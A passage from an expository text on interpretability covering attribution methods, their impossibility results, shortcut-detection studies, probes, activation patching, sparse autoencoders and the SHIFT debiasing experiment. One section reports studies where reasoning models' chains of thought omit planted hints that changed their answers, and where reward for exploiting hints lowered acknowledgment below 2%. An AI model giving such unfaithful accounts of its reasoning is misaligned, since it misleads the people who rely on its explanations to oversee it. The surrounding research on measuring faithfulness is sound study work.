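$$\text{Occ}_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ set to } b_i)$$

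This applies the definition of reliance to one input, with $b_i$ as the alternative value. The baseline sets the replacement for each part, such as a grey patch, a blur or a blank. A poor replacement can change the output apart from the effect of removing the original part, as with the silences that audio-language models identified as a "beep".

Integrated gradients needs a whole baseline input and a model whose output has a slope. The method moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line and adds up the slope with respect to feature $i$ along the way:

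$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big)\,d\alpha$$

Any part that equals its baseline value scores zero because of the factor $(x_i - b_i)$. With a black baseline, for example, the black patches on a cow always score zero.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Set every feature to its baseline value, then switch the features to their actual values one at a time and note how much each switch changes the output. The Shapley value of a feature is its average change over all possible orders:

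$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, and $v(S)$ is the output when the features in $S$ have their actual values and the others have baseline values. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature and passes a million at 20 features, so software uses a sample of them. The baseline can be a single input or a population of inputs. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) notes that SHAP, a widely used version of Shapley values, takes the training data as its baseline, while integrated gradients usually takes a single input.

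For the earlier classifier with the score $x_{\text{inv}} + 0.4\,x_{\text{sp}}$, changing the baseline changes the background's attribution score even though the model and the input (1, 1) stay the same. A baseline of (0, 0) gives the background 0.4 under all three methods, and a baseline of (−1, −1) gives it 0.8. If the baseline is the average cow photograph and 95% of cows stand on grass, then $b_{\text{sp}} = 0.9$ and the background gets only 0.04.

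*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses the agreement between SHAP and integrated gradients on a linear probe to check its calculations. The two methods agree there because the probe is linear, but they can give different scores when features interact.

### Two small examples

If $f = x_1 x_2$, the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0), removing either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives each a score of 1. Integrated gradients gives $x_1$ a score of 0.5, because the slope with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which equals $\alpha$ at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the baseline to the input, and $\int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = 0.5$. The Shapley value averages the effect of switching on $x_1$ over the two possible orders. Switching it on first changes nothing because $x_2$ is still 0, and switching it on second raises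 the output by 1, so its score is also 0.5.

A logical OR outputs 1 if either feature is 1. When both are 1, removing one changes nothing because the other keeps the output at 1, so occlusion gives both features 0. In the Shapley calculation, whichever feature comes first raises the output by 1 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.5 over the two orders. Integrated gradients needs a smooth version of OR, such as $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$. The slope for each feature along the line is $1-\alpha$, so each again gets 0.5.

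| Function at (1, 1) | Occlusion | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| $x_1$ OR $x_2$ | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Occlusion measures how the output changes when one feature is removed and the others stay. Shapley values divide the difference between the output on the input, $f(x)$, and on the baseline, $f(b)$, among the features. When two features both change from 0 to 1, Shapley values are the same whether the model needs both features or either one is enough. Integrated gradients divides the same difference according to the model's slopes at points between $b$ and $x$, which may be inputs that never occur. For example, the function $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2^2$ matches OR on all four combinations of 0 and 1, but for the same change integrated gradients gives 2/3 to $x_1$ and 1/3 to $x_2$, even though OR treats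 the two features alike.

The OR case matters most for finding shortcuts. Suppose a classifier answers "cow" whenever it detects either a cow's shape or grass. On a photograph of a cow in a pasture, removing either the cow or the grass alone changes nothing, so both get an occlusion score of zero. Yet the same classifier will label an empty meadow "cow". Such redundancy is common because a spurious feature usually accompanies the right answer. To expose it, an investigator has to remove the features together, or remove one on an input where the other is already missing. With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs to try and far more groups of three or more, so it helps to start with a guess about which features are involved.

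### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that any attribution method that is both complete and linear can be useless for working out how a model reacts to a small change in a feature. A method is complete if its scores always add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline (or its average output, if the baseline is a population). It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties, which people often cite as reasons to trust the scores.

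An attribution score that satisfies completeness may not show whether small changes to a feature affect the output. Suppose a model $f$ has one feature, with value $x = 1$ and baseline $b = 0$. Completeness requires the score to equal $f(1) - f(0)$, regardless of how $f$ behaves near 1. If $f$ rises from 0 to 1 by the midpoint and stays flat from there on, the score is 1, even though small changes around $x = 1$ have no effect on the output. If $f$ instead falls from 0 to −0.5 at the midpoint, then climbs back to 0 at $x = 1$ and keeps climbing, the score is 0, even though every small change around $x = 1$ affects the output.

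The theorem extends this to many features under two assumptions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around its value, with some of the baseline lying outside the range of changes in question. And the family of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near $x$ with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, which ordinary neural networks of moderate size can do. Then, for any rule that decides from the attribution score whether the model reacts to a feature,

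$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the chance that the rule flags a model that reacts, and specificity is the chance that it doesn't flag a model that doesn't react. Each is measured on the model of that kind for which the rule does worst. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit.

Worst cases may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores predicted how the output changed. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing on almost every dataset. Simpler methods based on the slope near the input did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method beat guessing by much on images. The image tests changed individual pixels, which few people ask about, so they are weaker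 evidence about whole objects or backgrounds.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then querying the model on changed inputs. By their formula, if the output can't change faster than the feature does, five random queries give over 90% sensitivity for detecting a 1% change in output when one feature moves by up to 5%. Testing ten features at once takes about 20,000 queries. Random querying is therefore practical for checking a few suspected features, but a general search takes many more queries.

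Two later results set other limits. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down which functions the model could be computing. They show that a slope or a single counterfactual isn't informative if the model could be any differentiable function, and that SHAP isn't if the model could be any decision tree. This applies to edits too, since one edited pair shows what the model does on that pair and little else. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns features that are strongly correlated, such as grass and the shape of a cow. Equally good models can rank such features in opposite orders, so no complete ranking can be both faithful to each model and the same across models. This is a problem if a ranking needs to stay the same after retraining, but it doesn't prevent measuring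 reliance in one fixed model.

### Tests on models with known shortcuts

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built models known to rely on a shortcut and checked whether explanations revealed it. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to one class in each dataset. To measure a model's spurious score, they took inputs that lacked the signal and that the model assigned to another class, added the signal, and calculated the share that switched to the signal's class. They counted models scoring above 0.85 as spurious and models scoring below 0.1 on every signal as normal. The spurious score is itself an edit test, so they used editing as the ground truth for judging the explanations.

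They measured how visually similar each explanation was to an ideal map that marks only the tag. On the index they used, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate similarity and anything above 0.75 is high. The table gives the average similarity for images that contain the tag. SmoothGrad averages slopes over noisy copies of the input, and guided backpropagation uses a modified slope.

| Method | Hands: model relies on tag | Hands: model ignores tag | Dogs: model relies on tag | Dogs: model ignores tag |
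|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (slope at the input) | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The methods mark the tag when a model relies on it, but they also mark it when the model ignores it, so someone who saw only the map would wrongly conclude that the model relies on the tag. On the dog images, the plain gradient resembled the ideal map more closely for the model that ignored the tag. None of the methods reliably showed reliance on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

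Adebayo and colleagues also considered an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at images without it. They compared the maps of spurious and normal models on such images, reasoning that very similar maps would give no warning. On the hand images, the similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation but only 0.35 to 0.39 for the other methods, so most of the maps differed. This result is less damning than the paper's conclusion suggests. However, a real engineer has no normal model for comparison, and a map of an image without a tag can't point to the tag.

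Their more direct study asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. Participants who saw no explanations and no warning gave the spurious model a median of 4, the same as the normal model. Those who saw explanations but no warning gave the spurious model a 3, which suggests they doubted it but did not reject it. The only group to reject it, with a median of 2, was warned about possible spurious signals and used TCAV, a method that measures how sensitive the output is to a concept the user names in advance.

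*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) defends explanations, claiming in its subtitle that some may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task. More recent evidence mostly points against this defense, and it bears on the best-known success of attribution. In that case, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that explanations for horse pictures highlighted a photographer's watermark, and that the watermark was unevenly distributed between the classes.

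Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether the method would have marked the watermark anyway. They trained some networks on photographs with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, and others on photographs with the watermark on half of each class or on none. The first group clearly learned to rely on the watermark. Their AUROC (the chance of scoring a random dog above a random cat, where 0.5 is guessing) fell from 0.92 on a test set where the watermark predicted the animal to 0.79 on one where it didn't. Networks trained with the watermark on half of each class scored 0.89 on both test sets.

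The attribution scores barely reflected this difference. Five common methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance of the whole image, whichever data the network had trained on. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in importance, while whether the watermark had predicted the animal in training explained 2% or 3%. The watermark's importance was highest in networks trained without any watermarks.

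Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores mainly follow bright and sharp-edged parts of the image. When they reversed the colour code so that dark pixels had high numbers, several methods gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it. The formula for integrated gradients suggests why, since with a baseline of zero, pixels with high numbers get a large factor $(x_i - b_i)$. However, the researchers took absolute values, which discards whether the watermark pushed the answer towards "dog" or "cat". A signed score might separate the networks better. But people commonly read heat maps by how bright a region is, and they could not have identified the network with the problem that way.

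Some shortcuts can't show up on a heat map. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier of sheep and cows trained with an artificial patch. At test time it often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. The patch's absence caused the error, and a heat map of the test image can't mark something that isn't there. Occlusion misses it too if the baseline means "no patch", because the image already has no patch and the score is zero. An investigator would have to add the patch to the image or look for it in the training data.

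Tests of attribution methods also give conflicting results, which makes it hard to say how good a method is overall. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) separates the features that determine the label from the features that influence the model. Only the second set concerns reliance, and a method that correctly marks a shortcut looks wrong when it is scored against the first. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025), scoring against the features planted in the data favoured the explanations for one class in seven of eight datasets, while scoring by removing the marked parts and measuring the change in output favoured the other class in six of the eight.

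### Testing what a language model writes about its reasons

Many language models write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a shortcut appears in these steps, the investigator has a candidate to test without having to search for one. But the chain of thought is itself an output of the model, and it can omit factors that influenced the answer.

The standard experiment plants a factor whose influence is easy to measure:

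1. Put a multiple-choice question to the model and record its answer.
2. Put the same question again with a hint, such as a claim that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the cases where the answer changes to the hinted option.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2025 for *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that, in their test, when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When training rewarded a model for exploiting hints, it exploited them more but mentioned them in less than 2% of cases.

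Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights are public, the newest from early 2026. Each model got 498 questions with six types of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. The five types that consist of added text changed the answer to the hinted option 10,276 times. Young used two methods to count how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint. One used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other accepted any reasoning that matched a list of key phrases and sent the rest to three other language models.

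| Model | Acknowledged, phrases and panel (%) | Acknowledged, Sonnet judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6 | 89.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7 | 84.9 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9 | 81.0 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 96.0 | 75.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8 | 74.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9 | 68.3 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 75.1 | 62.8 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 67.4 | 60.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.2 | 56.9 |
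| QwQ-32B | 66.5 | 56.3 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1 | 39.7 |

Model size explained almost none of the variation, but the counting method mattered a lot. For the professor's opinion, the acknowledgment rate was 97.3% by phrases and panel but 53.9% by the Sonnet judge, probably because the reasoning usually mentioned the professor without giving the opinion as the reason for the answer. A mention is enough for someone looking for features the model might rely on. DeepSeek-R1's rate of 74.8% is also almost double the 39% from Anthropic's experiment, which Young attributes to more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. The percentages depend on the hints and the judge as well as the model, so it makes little sense to quote one as a fixed property of the model.

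The lowest rate, 35.5%, was for a hint that the model itself had chosen this option in an earlier conversation. Some of these cases may be accidental switches, in which there was no influence to acknowledge. Young asked each question once without a hint, and language models can answer differently from one run to the next, a problem that *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises against all single-run tests of faithfulness. The sixth hint, which only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, gives a rough idea of how common accidents are, since answers switched to that option 186 times. If accidents produced that many switches for every hint, they would make up 29% of the 650 cases for the earlier-conversation hint but only 6% of the 3,232 cases for the most effective hint, a claim to have the answer key.

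A user who sees only the final answer will miss most of the acknowledgments in the reasoning trace. Using a keyword search, Young found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but the prompt asked the model to select one option, so its reply may have been too brief to include reasons.

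Models may also acknowledge hints more readily when they point to a wrong answer. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A shortcut learned in training is usually a helpful hint, since it gives the right answer most of the time.

### Does an unmentioned hint make the account false?

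Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a written account has to leave things out, so one that omits the hint may still describe real reasoning. They ran the hint experiment on three small models, which failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of cases. They then sampled the reasoning many times for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned it rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the others. When the hint was hidden in formatting or metadata, drawing more samples hardly raised that chance.

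They also replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In many settings, this changed the answer in over 20% of the cases where the reasoning hadn't mentioned the hint, so the reasoning had affected those answers. A further analysis found that reasoning could carry part of the hint's effect to the answer without naming the hint. These results support the view that chain of thought is part of the computation, but they are of little help to someone searching for a shortcut. For example, a model may argue plausibly for option C because a professor favours C, and that argument may then produce the answer without mentioning the professor.

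*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applies a similar test to single steps and calls the reasoning of most leading models "decorative", because few of their steps are necessary for the answer. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, under 18% of steps were necessary, while Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 54% on school mathematics problems. But the test is occlusion applied to sentences, so it has the same weakness that the OR example shows. If the model can recover a missing step from the question or the other steps, removing that step changes nothing, even if the model used it when it was there.

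The strongest evidence in favour of stated reasons comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They argue that hint tests lose their value as models improve, because better models stop falling for hints. Instead they measured whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. A model judged, for instance, whether a patient had heart disease and explained why. Another language model then predicted its answer for a real patient who differed in at most two details, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

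$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is 0.3. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the NSG ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. Explanations of the same answers by other models, even stronger ones, raised accuracy less, which suggests that a model's explanations draw on information about itself that other models lack.

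Still, the best explanations corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions, and some made things worse. The explanation led all five predicting models to the wrong answer in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for the tiny Qwen 3 0.6B. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and said it did so on the principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved into the men, showing that its choice depended on sex, which its explanation had left out.

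*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) finds unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks even without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time.

### From an explanation to a test

An attribution score or a stated reason can serve as a hypothesis if someone can turn it into a prediction that might fail. Lee and colleagues make this demand of interpretability in general, and repeat a complaint by Leavitt and Morcos that heat maps often work as descriptive aids instead of testable claims. "The model looked at the grass" predicts nothing. "With sand in place of grass, the score for 'cow' will fall by at least 0.1" does. The output in hand determines which test to run:

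| Output | Hypothesis it can support | Test that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Large occlusion score | This answer depends on this part | Replace the part with several realistic alternatives that keep the correct answer the same |
| Occlusion score near zero | None alone | Remove the part together with others that could stand in for it |
| Large Shapley or integrated gradients score | The part matters alone or in combination | Edit it alone, then together with correlated parts |
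| Heat map that marks the same thing on many inputs | The thing is a candidate shortcut | Add it and remove it on matched inputs |
| Stated reason that names a cue | The cue influenced the answer | Change only the cue and run both versions many times |
| Stated reason that omits a cue | None | The same test, if there is another ground for suspicion |

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a single changed answer isn't enough to show that the cue made a difference. The investigator should compare how often the answer changes when the cue changes with how often it changes when the prompt stays the same. If the cue makes a difference on this input, the matched pairs and the counter-evidence examples of Ravuru and Srivastava can show whether it does so across a population of inputs.

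## Looking inside the model: features that are present and features that are used

Editing inputs can show that a model relies on a feature, but only if someone has thought of the feature and can change it without changing others. Researchers who have the model's weights can also change its activations. They can alter one part of an activation and leave the rest unchanged, which is hard to do with a photograph or a sentence, and they can look for features that nobody suspected. But an activation is a list of unlabeled numbers, so every result depends on a claim about what some part of it represents.

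### What a probe can show

A linear probe takes an activation vector $h$ and estimates the probability that the input has some property, such as grass:

$$p(\text{grass} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training sets the weights $w$ and $b$ using activations from photographs with known backgrounds, while the model itself stays fixed.

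This procedure doesn't use the model's output. Suppose the activation has three coordinates, $h_3$ is 1 for grass and −1 for sand, and the rest of the model computes its score as $0.4h_1 + h_2$. A probe can detect grass perfectly from $h_3$, but changing $h_3$ never changes the score. Ordinary training doesn't penalize a model for carrying information that it doesn't use.

A probe can also detect something other than the property it is meant to detect. If 95% of cows stand on grass and 95% of camels on sand, a probe for the ground that detects only the animal's shape will still be right 95% of the time. Testing it on cows on sand and camels on grass would expose the mistake. Low accuracy doesn't show that the information is absent either, because a linear probe can miss information stored in a nonlinear form. In Huang and Chang's shape-counting model, a probe could barely read the count from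 some vectors, but replacing those vectors still changed the model's answer.

### Ablation and interchange interventions

To find out whether the model uses a part of its activations, someone has to change that part. Ablation does this in three steps:

1. Run the model on an input and record the output.
2. Run it again, and when the computation reaches the chosen part, overwrite its value with a neutral one.
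3. Let the model finish from there and compare the two outputs.

The neutral value is usually zero or the part's average activation over a dataset. Zero can be a poor choice if the activation is never near zero on real inputs, because the output may then change only because the activation is unusual.

An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, takes the replacement from a second input, the donor. The researcher runs the donor and saves its activation, then runs the base input and overwrites part of its activation with the donor's. The part can be a whole layer, a single unit, or a set of directions that cut across many units. For a set of directions, the new activation is

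$$r_{\text{new}} = (I - Q^\top Q)\,r_{\text{base}} + Q^\top Q\,r_{\text{donor}}$$

The rows of $Q$ are the chosen directions, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others. Multiplying an activation by $Q^\top Q$ keeps only the part along those directions, and multiplying by $I - Q^\top Q$ keeps the rest.

For example, let the base activation be (2, 1), the donor activation (−1, 3) and the candidate direction the first coordinate, so that $Q = (1\;\;0)$. The rest of the model multiplies the coordinates by the readout weights (0.4, 1) and adds the results. The swap turns (2, 1) into (−1, 1), and the score falls from 1.8 to 0.6. Other changes to the same activation have different effects:

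| Change | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 1.8 |
| First coordinate from donor | (−1, 1) | 0.6 |
| Second coordinate from donor | (2, 3) | 3.8 |
| Whole activation from donor | (−1, 3) | 2.6 |
| First coordinate set to zero | (0, 1) | 1.0 |
| First coordinate set to an average of 1.5 | (1.5, 1) | 1.6 |

The swap shows that the score depends on the first coordinate on this input. The size of the effect depends on the replacement. The score falls by 1.2 with the donor's value, 0.8 with zero and 0.2 with the average. If the model answers "cow" when the score is above zero, none of these replacements changes the answer.

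The swap doesn't establish that the first coordinate represents the ground. If the donor shows a camel on sand, the coordinate could represent the animal instead. To tell which, the researcher needs some donors that differ from the base only in the ground and others that differ only in the animal. The second coordinate might also carry information about the ground, which this swap would leave unchanged. And the activation (−1, 1) combines values from two inputs, so perhaps no real photograph produces it. To claim that the model relies on grass, the researcher therefore needs evidence both that editing the ground in a photograph changes the coordinate and that changing the coordinate changes the output.

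### Distributed Alignment Search

In the example, the candidate direction was given, but Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) finds one by training. The researcher first writes down a hypothesis about the steps the model takes to reach its answer. DAS then searches for directions that behave like one of those steps when their values are swapped.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses such directions to predict whether a model's answers will be correct on unfamiliar inputs. In one task, the model must say whether an item's price lies between two bounds. A simple hypothesis is that the model separately checks whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, then answers "yes" if both are true. Suppose the base question has a price of 5 and bounds of 3 and 8, so the answer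 is "yes". The donor has the same price but bounds of 2 and 4, so the answer is "no". The price is above the lower bound in both questions, so swapping the direction for that check should leave the base answer at "yes". Swapping the direction for the upper-bound check should change it to "no". If the lower-bound direction actually carried the final answer, swapping it would also change the base answer to "no".

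DAS adjusts $Q$ to make the predicted answers as probable as possible over many pairs:

$$\ell_Q = \mathbb{E}_i\left[-\,y_i^{\text{cf}} \cdot \log y_i^{\text{new}}\right]$$

Here $y_i^{\text{cf}}$ marks the answer that the hypothesis predicts for pair $i$ after the swap, and $y_i^{\text{new}}$ contains the probabilities that the model gives to each answer after the swap. The model's own weights stay fixed. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs on which the model's answer after the swap matches the prediction:

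$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{answer}_i^{\text{new}} = \text{answer}_i^{\text{cf}}\right]$$

An IIA of 80% may mean very little. If the hypothesis predicts no change on 80 of 100 pairs and the model answers the base questions correctly, a swap that has no effect scores 80%. It is safer to calculate IIA separately for the pairs whose answer should change, and on pairs that were not used to find $Q$.

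### How sparse autoencoders propose features

DAS can't begin without a hypothesis. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) proposes features without one. It is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them at a time:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction, $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is on this input, $b$ is a constant, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the part that the SAE fails to rebuild. With directions of length 1, the loss that training minimizes is

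$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\Big]$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt activation. The first term penalizes poor rebuilding and the second penalizes activity, so most features stay at zero on most inputs. The hope is that each feature then responds to one thing that a person can recognize, which single neurons rarely do.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. The largest had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token (a word or piece of a word), and the SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature was active on both mentions and images of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. But about 65% of the features in the largest SAE were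 never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Templeton and colleagues also acknowledge that they lack a rigorous way to check whether the features capture the model's computations.

People name an SAE feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. The name is therefore a claim about correlation, and someone still has to test whether the model uses the feature. Separate ablations of thousands of features would take too long, so researchers often estimate the effects from slopes, a method called attribution patching:

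$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = \nabla_a m\big|_{a_{\text{base}}} \cdot (a_{\text{donor}} - a_{\text{base}})$$

Here $m$ is the measured output and $a$ is the feature's activation. In the worked example, the slope is 0.4 and the change is −3, so the estimate is −1.2. This is exact because the readout is linear. For a real network, the estimate is approximate, but two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for all the features at once.

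### Repairing a classifier that had learned gender

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used these tools to repair a classifier without any data that separated the right feature from the wrong one. Their data came from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labeled with occupation and gender. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

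The classifier was a linear layer on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model whose weights stayed fixed. It averaged the activations over all the words of a biography. Marks and colleagues repaired it in four steps, which they call SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming):

1. They estimated how much each SAE feature affected the classifier's accuracy on the training data, and kept the 67 with the largest effects.
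2. They inspected each feature by reading the passages on which it was most active and listing the words whose probabilities changed most when they ablated it.
3. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to the task and set them to zero.
4. As an optional last step, they retrained the linear layer on the same male professors and female nurses.

They removed a feature that was active on female-related words in biographies of women and that made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely. They kept one that was active on "nurse" and "RN".

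The table's gender column gives the share of the classifier's answers that match the person's gender, counting professor as male and nurse as female. A value of 50% means the answers have no relation to gender.

| Classifier | Profession (%) | Gender (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
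| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 SAE features removed, chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Because the four groups are equal in size, the first two figures for the original classifier imply an accuracy of about 99% on male professors and female nurses and about 25% on the other two groups. After SHIFT without retraining, the implied accuracies are about 93% and 85%.

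Retraining helped even though gender still predicted every label in the data. This makes sense if the ablation had removed most of the information about gender, since the new linear layer then had to use something else.

The comparison with neurons supports using SAEs. Marks and colleagues tried to run SHIFT on neurons but could interpret essentially none of them. They then used the balanced data, which SHIFT doesn't have, to choose which neurons to remove, and still reached only 75.5% accuracy. Concept bottleneck probing, which describes each biography by its similarity to 20 chosen words such as "hospital" and "tenure", was also less accurate than SHIFT. It requires someone to list what is relevant in advance, which SHIFT avoids by having a person look at the features and pick out the irrelevant ones.

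But the test was not blind, because Marks and colleagues judged the features themselves and had built the dataset so that gender would be the shortcut. People who did not know about the shortcut might have judged some features differently.

### What later work found about the repair

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the human judge with a language model and repeated the procedure on Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B. Removing features again improved the biased classifiers. They measured the improvement as a share of what was possible:

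$$S = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

The accuracies are those of the biased classifier before and after ablation and of a classifier trained for the intended label. By this formula, SHIFT without retraining scored 0.86 in the original experiment. *SAEBench* (2025) adopted the measure as a standard test of SAEs, and *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) still uses it. However, both use a probe trained on the known spurious label to choose which features to remove. Their scores therefore measure how cleanly an SAE isolates a known label such as gender, but not whether someone who wasn't looking for gender would have found it using the SAE.

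The repair was less successful on larger models. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, report these results for two Gemma models:

| Classifier | 2B: profession (%) | 2B: worst group (%) | 9B: profession (%) | 9B: worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.6 | 4.1 | 70.8 | 23.4 |
| SHIFT | 72.8 | 43.7 | 77.1 | 67.9 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 90.1 | 86.8 | 94.7 | 91.5 |
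| SHIFT with retraining | 94.2 | 92.4 | 96.0 | 90.3 |
| Trained on balanced data | 95.1 | 91.7 | 95.7 | 90.5 |

Without retraining, SHIFT recovered only 13% of the possible improvement on the smaller Gemma model and 25% on the larger one, far below concept bottleneck probing. The ablation probably disturbed the activations enough that the old linear layer no longer fitted them, which would explain why retraining restored the accuracy. Remaining gender information probably wasn't the main problem, because the gender measure fell to about 52% on both models. Judging the features by the ablation alone would therefore underestimate how well they isolated gender.

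A more serious criticism is that the task is too easy. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* supports this with a much simpler repair, deleting gender-related words. A classifier trained on the biased data without those words, using only a model's first-layer representation of each word, got 92.7% on unbiased data, compared with 89% for the equivalent classifier trained on unbiased data. These results come from a different model and a single random seed, and Pythia's own word representations reportedly worked less well. Still, the results suggest that the original experiment didn't need features more abstract than "he", "she" and first names.

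The best reply is that deleting gendered words requires knowing that gender is the problem, whereas SHIFT shows the features to someone who may not know. But the original experiment doesn't test this advantage either, because the people who judged the features already knew that gender was the problem. A better test would use a shortcut that isn't tied to particular words and wouldn't tell the judges what it is.

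### Attribution graphs for a single prompt

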